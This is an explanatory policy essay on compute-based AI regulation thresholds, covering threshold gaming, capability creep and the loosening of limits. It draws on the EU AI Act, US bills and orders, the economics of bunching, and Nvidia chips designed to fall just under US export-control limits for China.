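# Threshold gaming, capability creep and the loosening of AI prohibition lines

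## What a line between permitted and prohibited AI consists of

A prohibition line is the legal boundary between the AI systems or hardware that a government permits and those it forbids. Most lines that legislators have drawn or proposed for AI are defined by a number, such as the speed of a chip or the amount of computation used to train a model. Such a line can lose its effect without anyone openly breaking the law. Developers may build products that fall just below it, technical progress may make the products below it more capable, or a government may move it.

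In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) imagine a developer that wants a more capable model than its existing "Model A", which lies below a regulatory threshold (the number at which a legal duty or ban begins). The duties apply if the developer trains a new "Model B" from scratch and passes the threshold. They may not apply if it instead fine-tunes Model A, training it further on specially prepared data, because the US order they examined left it unclear whether the extra computation counted.

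In a hypothetical case, Model A took 9 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, and the limit is 10^25. The developer could have paid for a larger run, but may have chosen this size to stay under the limit and spent the money it saved on fine-tuning. That would be threshold gaming, which means designing a product to measure just below a threshold while keeping as much as possible of what the legislator wanted to restrict.

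Suppose instead that no one tries to design around the limit. Three years later, another developer uses the same 9 × 10^24 operations with better training methods and produces a model stronger than the old Model B. The limit hasn't changed, but the new model falls outside the rule even though the weaker Model B fell within it. This is called capability creep. In a third case, the legislator raises the limit to 10^26, and Model B falls outside the rule without any change to the model. When governments repeatedly raise a limit under pressure, and each increase is hard to reverse, the process is called ratcheting.

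Threshold gaming shows up as a cluster of products just under the limit, capability creep as rising test scores among models trained with the same amount of computation, and a loosened line as an amendment in the official record. Real cases can be harder to classify, since a developer may adopt a more efficient training method partly to save money and partly to stay under the legal limit. The useful test is whether the developer would have built the same product without the limit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) relies on much the same distinction when it describes efficiency gains as "an incremental progression of techniques rather than an active circumvention".

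Threshold gaming and capability creep also need different remedies. A clause against evasion does nothing about creep, because creep involves no evasion. Lowering the threshold does address creep, but only if someone has the power to change it, and that power usually allows them to raise it as well.

### The parts of a rule

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act contains all the parts such a rule needs. The danger is "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. No instrument measures systemic risk, so the Act relies on a measurable proxy, the cumulative computation used in training. The threshold is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

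Another part of the line is the legal consequence of crossing it. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and intrusion. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

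Using a computation threshold to identify dangerous models relies on two inferences, one from computation to capability and another from capability to harm. Either can fail, and the Act allows for this on both sides of the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above 10^25 may contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools. The European threshold is therefore a presumption that either party can try to rebut, which makes it more flexible than a fixed cut-off but also more open to dispute.

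The last part is the authority to change the number. Article 51 lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, which does not require a new statute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set an interim figure of 10^26 operations and directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency set the threshold from 2027.

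The goal the law sets for that authority matters as much as who the authority is. Under EU law, the threshold should "reflect the state of the art", in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models. These two goals can require opposite changes. The threshold should fall if better methods make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computation, but it should rise if the most advanced models keep getting larger and the rule is meant to cover only them. In the second case, models that once seemed dangerous enough to regulate will drop out of scope even though they are as capable as before.

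### Lines that report, license and forbid

The effect of a numerical threshold depends heavily on what happens to developers who cross it. Under a reporting threshold, a developer may go ahead but must disclose certain information to the government or the public. Executive Order 14110 set such a threshold at 10^26 operations, above which developers had to notify the government, describe how they protected their models and hand over the results of adversarial safety tests. The EU's threshold also requires providers to reduce risks, but a provider that does so needs no prior permit.

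A licensing line forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Under US export controls, for example, an exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship certain AI chips above set levels of processing performance. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create something close to a licensing line for AI models. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without first complying with its duties towards a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the bill's threshold at 10^26 operations.

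A prohibition offers no way to apply for permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw building or deploying AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill also sets a line that companies could eventually cross with permission. It would pause work on systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, and afterwards require any company building or selling them to have a charter from a new federal department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

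Setting a threshold in the wrong place does more harm when it triggers a prohibition than when it triggers a reporting duty. A reporting threshold that is too low makes some developers file unnecessary reports, whereas a prohibition threshold that is too low makes them lose a product, and one that is too high leaves dangerous systems legal. Because more is at stake, companies will probably try harder to stay under a prohibition threshold and lobby harder to have it moved. Regulators who rely on experience with mild reporting rules may therefore underestimate the pressure a ban would face.

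### Training compute as the proxy

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. People easily confuse this amount of work with the speed of the machine doing it. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second in a common number format. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly 5,300 such chips running for ten weeks. In practice it would take more chips or more time, because chips in a real training run fall short of their theoretical speed.

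Regulators chose training computation as a measure for two main reasons. First, it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the amount of computation used in training and a model's prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Second, developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve chips, power and money in advance, whereas they can test capabilities only once there is something to test. Having an early estimate is the decisive advantage for a rule meant to take effect before a dangerous system appears.

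Heim and Koessler also see practical merits in measuring training compute. It is inexpensive to calculate, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. They argue that the measure is fairly hard to cheat, because cutting compute generally cuts capability too. Pistillo and Villalobos are less confident, and identify several techniques that save training compute while preserving or even increasing what a model can do. The two positions are partly compatible, since less compute does mean a weaker model when methods stay fixed, but developers who can change their methods can exploit loopholes.

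The measure has other weaknesses, and its defenders concede most of them. Some models that took enormous computation to train pose little danger, and some small specialised ones may pose a great deal. Algorithmic efficiency also keeps improving, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. There is no standard way to count compute either. The EU's recitals include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total. But they also acknowledge that the techniques developers apply after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The 1% figure is also out of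 date, since developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning after pre-training than they did in early 2024.

When California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, he asked whether regulation should be based on the cost and computation behind a model or on an evaluation of the system's actual risks. Heim and Koessler propose using both compute and risk evaluation, for different purposes. They treat a compute threshold as an initial filter, which should ensure that regulators can see potentially dangerous models and that companies spend adequate resources on understanding them. Closer examination of the models that the filter catches, including tests of capability, should then determine which safeguards are necessary. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold may trigger precautionary safeguards, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

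This is a strong case for using compute to trigger scrutiny, but a weak one for using it as the boundary of a permanent ban. A filter can be crude if a second stage corrects its mistakes, though that stage can only correct mistakes about the models the filter catches. A ban based on compute alone would have no second stage. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill fits this account better than expected, because it is a precaution with a stated condition for ending it.

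### Compute lines in force and proposed

The table shows where the main lines stood in early October 2026.

| Rule | Compute line | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate, report incidents and secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties; large developers must publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
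| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Safety-framework and incident-reporting duties for large developers | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 | Temporary pause, then charter and federal approval; the permanent ban itself depends on capability | Introduced September 2026; in committee |

The EU's July 2026 amendments to its AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk applications, but the obligations for the largest general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The superintelligence bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the head of the new department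 would adjust the bill's number every year.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. A few weeks earlier, Pistillo and Villalobos had used a public database to find about 20 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and none known to exceed the order's threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about four times a year. At that rate, the leading models cover the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 20 months.

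### Why permanence makes the problem harder

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. If that took two or three years, a rough numerical threshold might be good enough for that period. The ban on superintelligence has no end date, so it has to remain effective despite products designed close to the line, new training methods, and future governments with the power to amend or repeal it.

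Small yearly risks add up over such a period. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 5% chance of loosening the line each year, and that the years are independent. The chance that the line has not been loosened is then about 90% after two years and about 8% after fifty. Independence is a questionable assumption, since a ban that has stood for decades may acquire inspectors, treaties and habits that make it harder to remove. The risk from technical progress is less likely to fall with time. Useful training methods rarely disappear once researchers have published them, so the pressure from creep on a fixed compute threshold tends to grow over time.

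The bill's sponsors avoid part of this difficulty by defining superintelligence by what a system can do, so a superintelligent system would stay illegal however little compute it took to train. But inspectors can test capabilities only in a system that exists, and the ban is meant to prevent such a system from being built. Enforcers would need an earlier warning sign, and training compute, despite the faults described above, is the most practical one regulators have adopted so far.

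## Threshold gaming: why firms build to just below a limit

A firm that games a threshold stays within the law by keeping below a limit it would have exceeded without the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for a wider class of conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run contrary to its intent and make economic sense for the firm. This class includes the abuse of exemptions, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Threshold gaming includes only cases where the legal boundary is a number.

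Gaming differs from evasion, which is illegal. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and reports 9 × 10^24 has broken the law, and a competent inspector could prove it. A developer that games the threshold really does use 9 × 10^24, so an inspector would find no violation. Gaming also differs from ordinary compliance, in which a firm either crosses the line and carries out the duties or never wanted to cross it.

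Gaming is harder to distinguish from the response the regulator wanted. Suppose a government bans the export of chips above a certain speed. A manufacturer that responds with a chip that is slower in every respect is doing what the government wanted, even if the chip is only 1% under the limit and the manufacturer cares only about keeping its customers. But a manufacturer is gaming the rule if it lowers only the speed that the rule measures and compensates with faster memory, so that the chip does the work that worries the government almost as well as before. This is true even if it explains the design openly to the regulator. Nvidia's chips for China raise this question in practice. Yew and colleagues give an example from farming. When the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that fell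 outside the legal definition.

Whether a firm has gamed a threshold therefore depends on how much the danger falls when the measured figure falls, not on the firm's motive or its distance from the limit. If the measured figure falls by 20%, the rule has worked when the danger falls by about as much, but the firm has gamed it when the danger falls by only 2%. Many real products will lie somewhere in between, so gaming is a matter of degree, and to judge the degree someone has to say what danger the threshold is meant to reduce. People can disagree about that. The EU's AI Act aims both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a firm that stays under a threshold to save money could claim to be serving the first of these aims.

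### The economics of a notch

In economics, a notch is a point where a cost jumps. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a research review, distinguishes notches from kinks, where the cost doesn't jump but starts rising at a different rate, as when income above a threshold is taxed at a higher rate.

Let x be the size of a product on the scale the rule uses, and p(x) the profit it earns before any regulatory cost. If x is at or above the threshold T, the firm also pays a regulatory cost C. Let s be the firm's preferred size, where p is highest. If s is below T, the firm can ignore the rule. Otherwise, it can build at s and earn p(s) − C, or shrink the product to just below T and earn the profit at that size. It shrinks the product whenever C exceeds the resulting drop in p.

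Suppose sizes are whole numbers, the threshold is 100, reaching it costs a firm €10 million, and profit in millions of euros is 50 − 0.1(x − s)^2. The largest size a firm can choose without incurring that cost is 99.

| Preferred size | Profit lost by moving to 99 | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | €0.9 million | Moves to 99 |
| 106 | €4.9 million | Moves to 99 |
| 112 | €16.9 million | Stays at 112 and pays €10 million |

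A firm loses little profit by shrinking slightly from its preferred size, because profit hardly changes near its peak, but it saves the full €10 million as soon as it drops below 100. Suppose ten firms prefer each size. All those that prefer 100 to 108 move down to 99. A firm that prefers 109 would lose exactly the €10 million it saved by moving, so assume it stays. There are then 100 firms at 99 instead of ten, none from 100 to 108, and still ten at each size from 109 up. Economists call this pile-up bunching. A kink would also produce a pile-up, but with no gap above it, because a firm slightly over the threshold would pay only slightly more.

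Real firms can't adjust so exactly. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) adds these obstacles to adjustment, called frictions, to the standard model. It finds that the region above a notch then holds fewer firms than normal, rather than none, as the simple theory predicts. The paper's simulations suggest that methods that ignore frictions may underestimate how strongly people and firms respond.

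The larger C is, the wider the gap. If crossing the threshold cost €40 million in the example, the gap would run from 100 to 118. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some systems into line with the EU's AI Act costs up to €400,000. That is 0.8% of a €50 million training run, hardly enough to make a developer redesign it, although the duties on the largest models may well cost more.

Under a ban, a firm can't pay C and carry on, so every law-abiding firm that prefers 100 or more must come down to 99 or give up the product. In the example, a firm that prefers 121 still makes €1.6 million at 99, but one that prefers 122 would make a loss there and leaves the market. The pile-up at 99 grows from 100 firms to 230 and now includes firms that wanted to build far above the line. Those firms have the most to gain from any way of recovering what they lost under the ban.

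### The attribute nobody measures

Suppose a product's harm equals m + kz, where m is the attribute the rule measures, z is one it doesn't, and k is the harm from a unit of z relative to a unit of m. Without a limit, the firm spends on improving each attribute until the last euro earns the same return on both. Once m reaches the legal maximum, further spending on it earns nothing, so the firm has reason to spend more on z.

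Suppose a product has m = 120 and z = 20. To get under a limit of 100, the firm cuts m to 99. It then raises z to 30, beyond which buyers won't pay for more. Harm changes by −21 + 10k, so the limit reduces harm only if k is below 2.1. If k is 1, harm falls from 140 to 129, even though the firm recovered part of the loss. If k is 3, harm rises from 180 to 189, and the public would have been safer with no limit.

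Harm falls as long as k times the increase in z is smaller than the cut in m. A limit therefore works well when z is expensive to improve or does little damage. It works even better when z is useful only in combination with m. For example, extra memory adds little to a chip too slow to use it, so a manufacturer that has to lower the speed may also spend less on memory.

A limit is likely to work poorly when customers pay for the same thing that makes the product dangerous, because a firm that restores what the limit removed also restores the danger. AI models come close to this case, because greater capability makes a model more useful and, in the wrong hands, more dangerous. Besides fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos point to knowledge distillation as a way to match a larger model while staying below a compute threshold. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.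 Here m is training compute, and the training method is part of z.

### Evidence from cars, French firms and warships

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's rated fuel economy falls, and the fuel economy label required on every new car shows a rounded figure. A tiny improvement in the rating can therefore put a car into a lower tax step or raise the number on its label. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that automakers responded to both kinds of threshold by fine-tuning ratings so that cars just qualified for the better treatment. How far this counts as gaming depends on the changes behind the ratings. If they also reduce the fuel that drivers burn, the public gets some benefit in return for the lost tax, though perhaps one worth much less than the tax. A threshold also gives an automaker little reason to improve a car whose rating is well short of it.

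The best numbers come from France, where many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and establish a profit-sharing plan. It also faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more workers together. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and based their main estimates on some 200,000 manufacturers.

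Firm sizes normally follow a power law, so the number of firms falls with size along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The researchers used that line to estimate what the distribution of firm sizes in France would look like without the rules. The actual data have a bulge starting at around 46 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and a dip beyond it, after which the straight line resumes at a lower level. The United States has no such bulge.

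If the laws imposed only a one-off cost on reaching 50 workers, there would be a bulge and a valley, but the line would not resume at a lower level. The drop therefore pointed to a cost that grows with every worker, which Garicano and colleagues estimated as equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In an illustration of their model, even a 1% tax on labour and a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage leave no firms with between 49 and 60 employees.

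The French bulge is strong evidence for the notch model but not a pure example of gaming. A firm that stops hiring at 49 is actually smaller than it would have been, and the legislators were not trying to limit firms' size. But they did want large firms to give their workers certain protections, and some firms avoided that duty by staying below the threshold. The 49 employees of such a firm go without the works council they would have had if it had grown to 55.

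Warships are an older case, in which crossing the threshold had a legal consequence closer to a ban. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, printed in H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), classed a new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. Apart from listed exceptions, the five powers agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years. The treaty also capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and carriers, but not of cruisers, the next type down. Navies could build as many cruisers as they could afford, and they designed what became known as "treaty cruisers" to the 10,000-ton and 8-inch limits.

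The tonnage limit applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a fully manned and armed ship without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, presents this as a compromise that made for a more even match between an American ship and an Italian one. It also left fuel, and therefore range, partly outside the limit. Some navies cheated, and the blog names Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst offender. Exceeding the legal weight is evasion, however close to the limit a ship's designers claimed to be.

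Britain proposed the cruiser limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns so that it could keep ships it already had, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The limit had little to do with any judgement about how large a cruiser could safely be. A limit chosen in this way can also lead builders to make larger products than they otherwise would, which the simple notch model does not predict. A navy that expected its rivals to build 10,000-ton cruisers had reason to build them too, even if it would have preferred smaller, cheaper ships.

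### What bunching is evidence of

A pile-up just below a limit, with a shortage just above it, is good evidence that firms changed their products because of the limit. The inference depends on knowing roughly what the distribution would have looked like without the limit. For French firms, a power law and a foreign comparison provided that estimate. There are so few large AI models that a handful just under a threshold could be there by chance.

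Bunching doesn't prove that a limit has failed. In the worked example, the 90 firms that moved had preferred an average size of 104 and ended up at 99. If harm depends on size alone, their products became less harmful. But the size distribution would look the same if all 90 had made up the difference in some unmeasured attribute. To tell these cases apart, a regulator has to test what the products can do as well as measure their size. The treaty cruisers bunched just below their limit, but each displaced less than a third of the 35,000 tons that the treaty allowed a battleship, and the pause in battleship building was the larger part of the agreement.

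The absence of visible bunching proves even less. When Garicano and colleagues raised the typical measurement error in their model from about 16% to about 65%, the effect of the French laws almost disappeared from the graph, although firms were responding as strongly as before. Outside estimates of training compute are probably at least that rough, so a smooth-looking spread of models around 10^25 operations would not show that developers had stopped designing to the limit. In 2025, Yew and colleagues reported little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which they attributed to how new the law was.

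## AI chips designed to fit under US export limits, 2022 to 2025

US export controls on AI chips offer a fuller record of threshold gaming than the AI Act does so far. The limits are exact, the trade press reports each chip's specifications, and Nvidia has twice redesigned its products for China after the US government changed the rules. The small number of chips rules out a statistical test of bunching but makes it possible to check what Nvidia cut from each design and what it kept.

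### The two-part test of October 2022

In late August 2022, Nvidia and its competitor AMD disclosed that the US Commerce Department had put their most advanced chips under export control (Euronews, 2022). The published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed in October. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the operation in bits, so a chip performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scored 4,800. BIS would presume against granting most licences.

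The condition on data exchange, or interconnect bandwidth, reflects how developers train large models. They spread the work over thousands of chips that have to exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave the chips idle. Chips that are both fast and well connected are therefore the most useful for a supercomputer. But the rule applied only to chips with both properties, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either one.

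Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB/s. Its score was 4% over the limit and its link speed was exactly at the limit, so BIS may well have set the limits with this chip in mind. Nvidia replaced it in China with the A800. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reported that a Chinese distributor's specification suggested the A800 was compatible with the A100 but had links of only 400 GB/s. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, which was within about two months of the August notice.

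Nvidia could also have made the A100 legal by slowing its processing by 4%, but the next chip, the H100, shows why the company preferred to slow the links. The H100's processing score is about 15,800, so it would have had to lose 70% of its processing speed to get below 4,800. Instead, Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China's export ban* (2023) cites a Chinese industry source as saying that the H800 mainly reduced the transfer rate to about half the H100's. The H100's links carry 900 GB/s, and Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* gives 450 GB/s for the H800.

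Both chips were closer to the limit of 600 GB/s than they seem, because BIS added up all of a chip's connections except those to memory. The H100 has a separate 128 GB/s link to the rest of the computer. If the H800 kept that link, its total was 578 GB/s, about 4% under the limit.

Slower links between chips may not slow training much. In a hypothetical 100-hour training run, the chips spend 90 hours calculating and 10 hours waiting for data to cross these links. If Nvidia halves the speed of the links, the wait doubles and the run takes 110 hours. Engineers can reduce this delay by scheduling transfers while the chips are still calculating. The Bureau of Industry and Security reached a similar judgement about real chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which said that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability"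 to those that were.

### How BIS measured chips from October 2023

The 2023 rule dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, as the National Law Review noted, so a fast chip could no longer escape by having slow links. BIS kept the figure of 4,800 but tidied up the way exporters calculate it, and named the result total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second × bit length

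A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The rule and chip data sheets both count this as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. Chips usually work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. The H20, one of the chips Nvidia made in response to the rule, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2,368 at either length.

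Exporters must calculate TPP from a chip's speed on dense matrices. Advertised speeds often assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100 with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, about 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives 7,912 because it mistakes the dense figure for the sparse one and halves it again. This error makes the H100 look 3.3 times as fast as the H20, when it is 6.7 times as fast.

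The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. Wikipedia gives the area of the H100's silicon as 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure because a buyer could otherwise have combined many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. If an H100 were cut into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4. But the density test applies only from a TPP of 1,600, so ten pieces with a TPP of 1,583 each would escape both tests, though the buyer would have to connect ten chips instead of using one.

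For chips designed or marketed for data centres, BIS combined the two measures as follows.

| Tier | TPP and performance density | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Exporter needs a licence, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exporter may use a licence exception, but must notify BIS first and wait 25 days for any objection |
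| Outside both | Everything else | Exporter needs no licence under 3A090 |

Nvidia could have shipped a lower-tier chip to civilian customers after notifying BIS, unless BIS objected. By keeping its new chips outside both tiers, the company avoided giving BIS the chance to object.

### The H20, L20 and L2

Within weeks of the rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new data-centre chips for China, and described them as "perfectly straddling the line". The calculations support this description, and each chip is close to a different part of the limit.

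The H20 has a TPP of 2,368. It uses the same silicon design as the H100, which has an area of 814 mm², so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. This keeps it out of the lower tier, because the density limit is 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. At a TPP of 2,400 the limit drops to 1.6, and Nvidia would have needed more than 1,500 mm² of silicon to stay under it, nearly twice the area of an H100.

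The L20 has a lower TPP of 1,912 on a smaller piece of silicon, and its density of 3.13 is just below the 3.2 threshold. The L2's density of 5.2 would put it in the lower tier if its TPP were at least 1,600, but its TPP is 1,544, so density does not count. Nvidia's existing L4 uses the same silicon design as the L2, but its TPP of 1,936 and density of about 6.6 put it in the upper tier. Licence applications for the L4 are therefore presumed to be refused, while the L2, which is 20% slower, needs no licence.

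| Chip | Limit | Measured value | Margin | Time on sale before the next restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s interconnect | 400 GB/s | 33% | About a year |
| H800 | 600 GB/s interconnect | About 450 GB/s | 25%, or about 4% with the link to the computer | Nearly 7 months |
| H20 | TPP 2,400 and density 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | 1.3% and 9% | About a year from mass production |
| L20 | Density 3.2 | 3.13 | 2% | Not the target of the April 2025 requirement |
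| L2 | TPP 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% | Not the target of the April 2025 requirement |

The H20's figures come from the trade press. In the Nvidia forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, user 12150073, a would-be buyer, could not find an official data sheet and was told to ask the sales team. A small error in the figures could eliminate the 1.3% margin, but several outlets give the same ones.

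Nvidia reacted much faster than BIS. It had the A800 in production within about two months of the August notice, and BIS took about a year to close the gap. It had samples of the H20 a month after the 2023 rule, although TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* put volume production some months later. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025. Nvidia could move quickly partly because it was adapting existing silicon. It may also have anticipated the new measures, since BIS had consulted extensively on them with its technical advisory committees, which are its regular channel to industry.

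The rule covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore freely sell the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, even though its TPP of 1,936 matches that of the controlled L4, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS tried to limit relabelling by judging products on their technical characteristics. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that a version of the card with a cooler suited to servers would count as a data-centre board.

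The more powerful RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,280, which put it over the limit even as a gaming card, though sellers could still use the exception that required notifying BIS. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D. It had to cut TPP by a little over 9% to avoid the limit, a small loss for a card whose buyers mostly want to play games.

### Memory speed, which neither rule measured

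Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited how fast a chip could read its own memory. The 2022 limit on data exchange excluded traffic to memory, and total processing performance and performance density depend only on arithmetic and silicon area. The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. Nvidia also gave it the H100's full interconnect speed of 900 GB/s, because BIS no longer restricted that. The H20 therefore has slow arithmetic and fast connections, almost the reverse of the H800.

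Memory speed is especially important for inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. An H20 can read a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, or 70 gigabytes, about 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times, so a single user would get text about 19% faster from the H20. The H20's slower arithmetic doesn't change this, because it completes the roughly 140 billion operations for each token in half a millisecond, while reading the parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds.

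The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because a single pass through memory is enough for all of them while the arithmetic increases with every user. On the same figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. This simple calculation leaves out the memory that each conversation takes up, but it explains how a chip with 15% of the H100's processing speed can still beat it at some inference work. Before the H20 went on sale, Patel and colleagues projected that its lead would be over 20%.

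The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that BIS wrote its rules when inference played little part in building advanced models. Developers now use inference to generate training data and, in reinforcement learning, to produce large numbers of attempts from which a model learns. Recent models also use more computation when answering a question. In the previous section's formula, harm = m + kz, memory speed is part of the unmeasured z, and these new methods increased k. The H20 became more useful for developing advanced AI without any change to the chip or the rule, so a case of threshold gaming also became a case of capability creep.

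### What Chinese developers did with the chips

Chinese companies adopted the redesigned chips quickly. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800 by the time Nvidia announced it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised many US policymakers in early 2025 with its V3 and R1 models. The Institute for Progress reports that DeepSeek trained them largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s. H800 sales had lasted less than seven months and ended more than a year earlier, but closing the gap in the export limits did not affect the chips DeepSeek already had.

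The H20 sold in larger numbers. The Institute for Progress estimates that China had roughly a million by spring 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders for about 1.3 million more, worth over $16 billion. The think tank also cites Tencent's own reports as a sign that the company may have trained a large model on H20s, which would mean that buyers did not use the chip only for inference.

Matching the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which together draw about 2,700 watts instead of 700. That extra power is a heavy burden for anyone training a large model, as are the cost of the extra chips and the difficulty of coordinating them, so these purchases do not show that the controls had no effect. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". One executive's remark does not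 measure the loss, but it fits the hardware figures and comes from the company most often cited as evidence that the controls failed.

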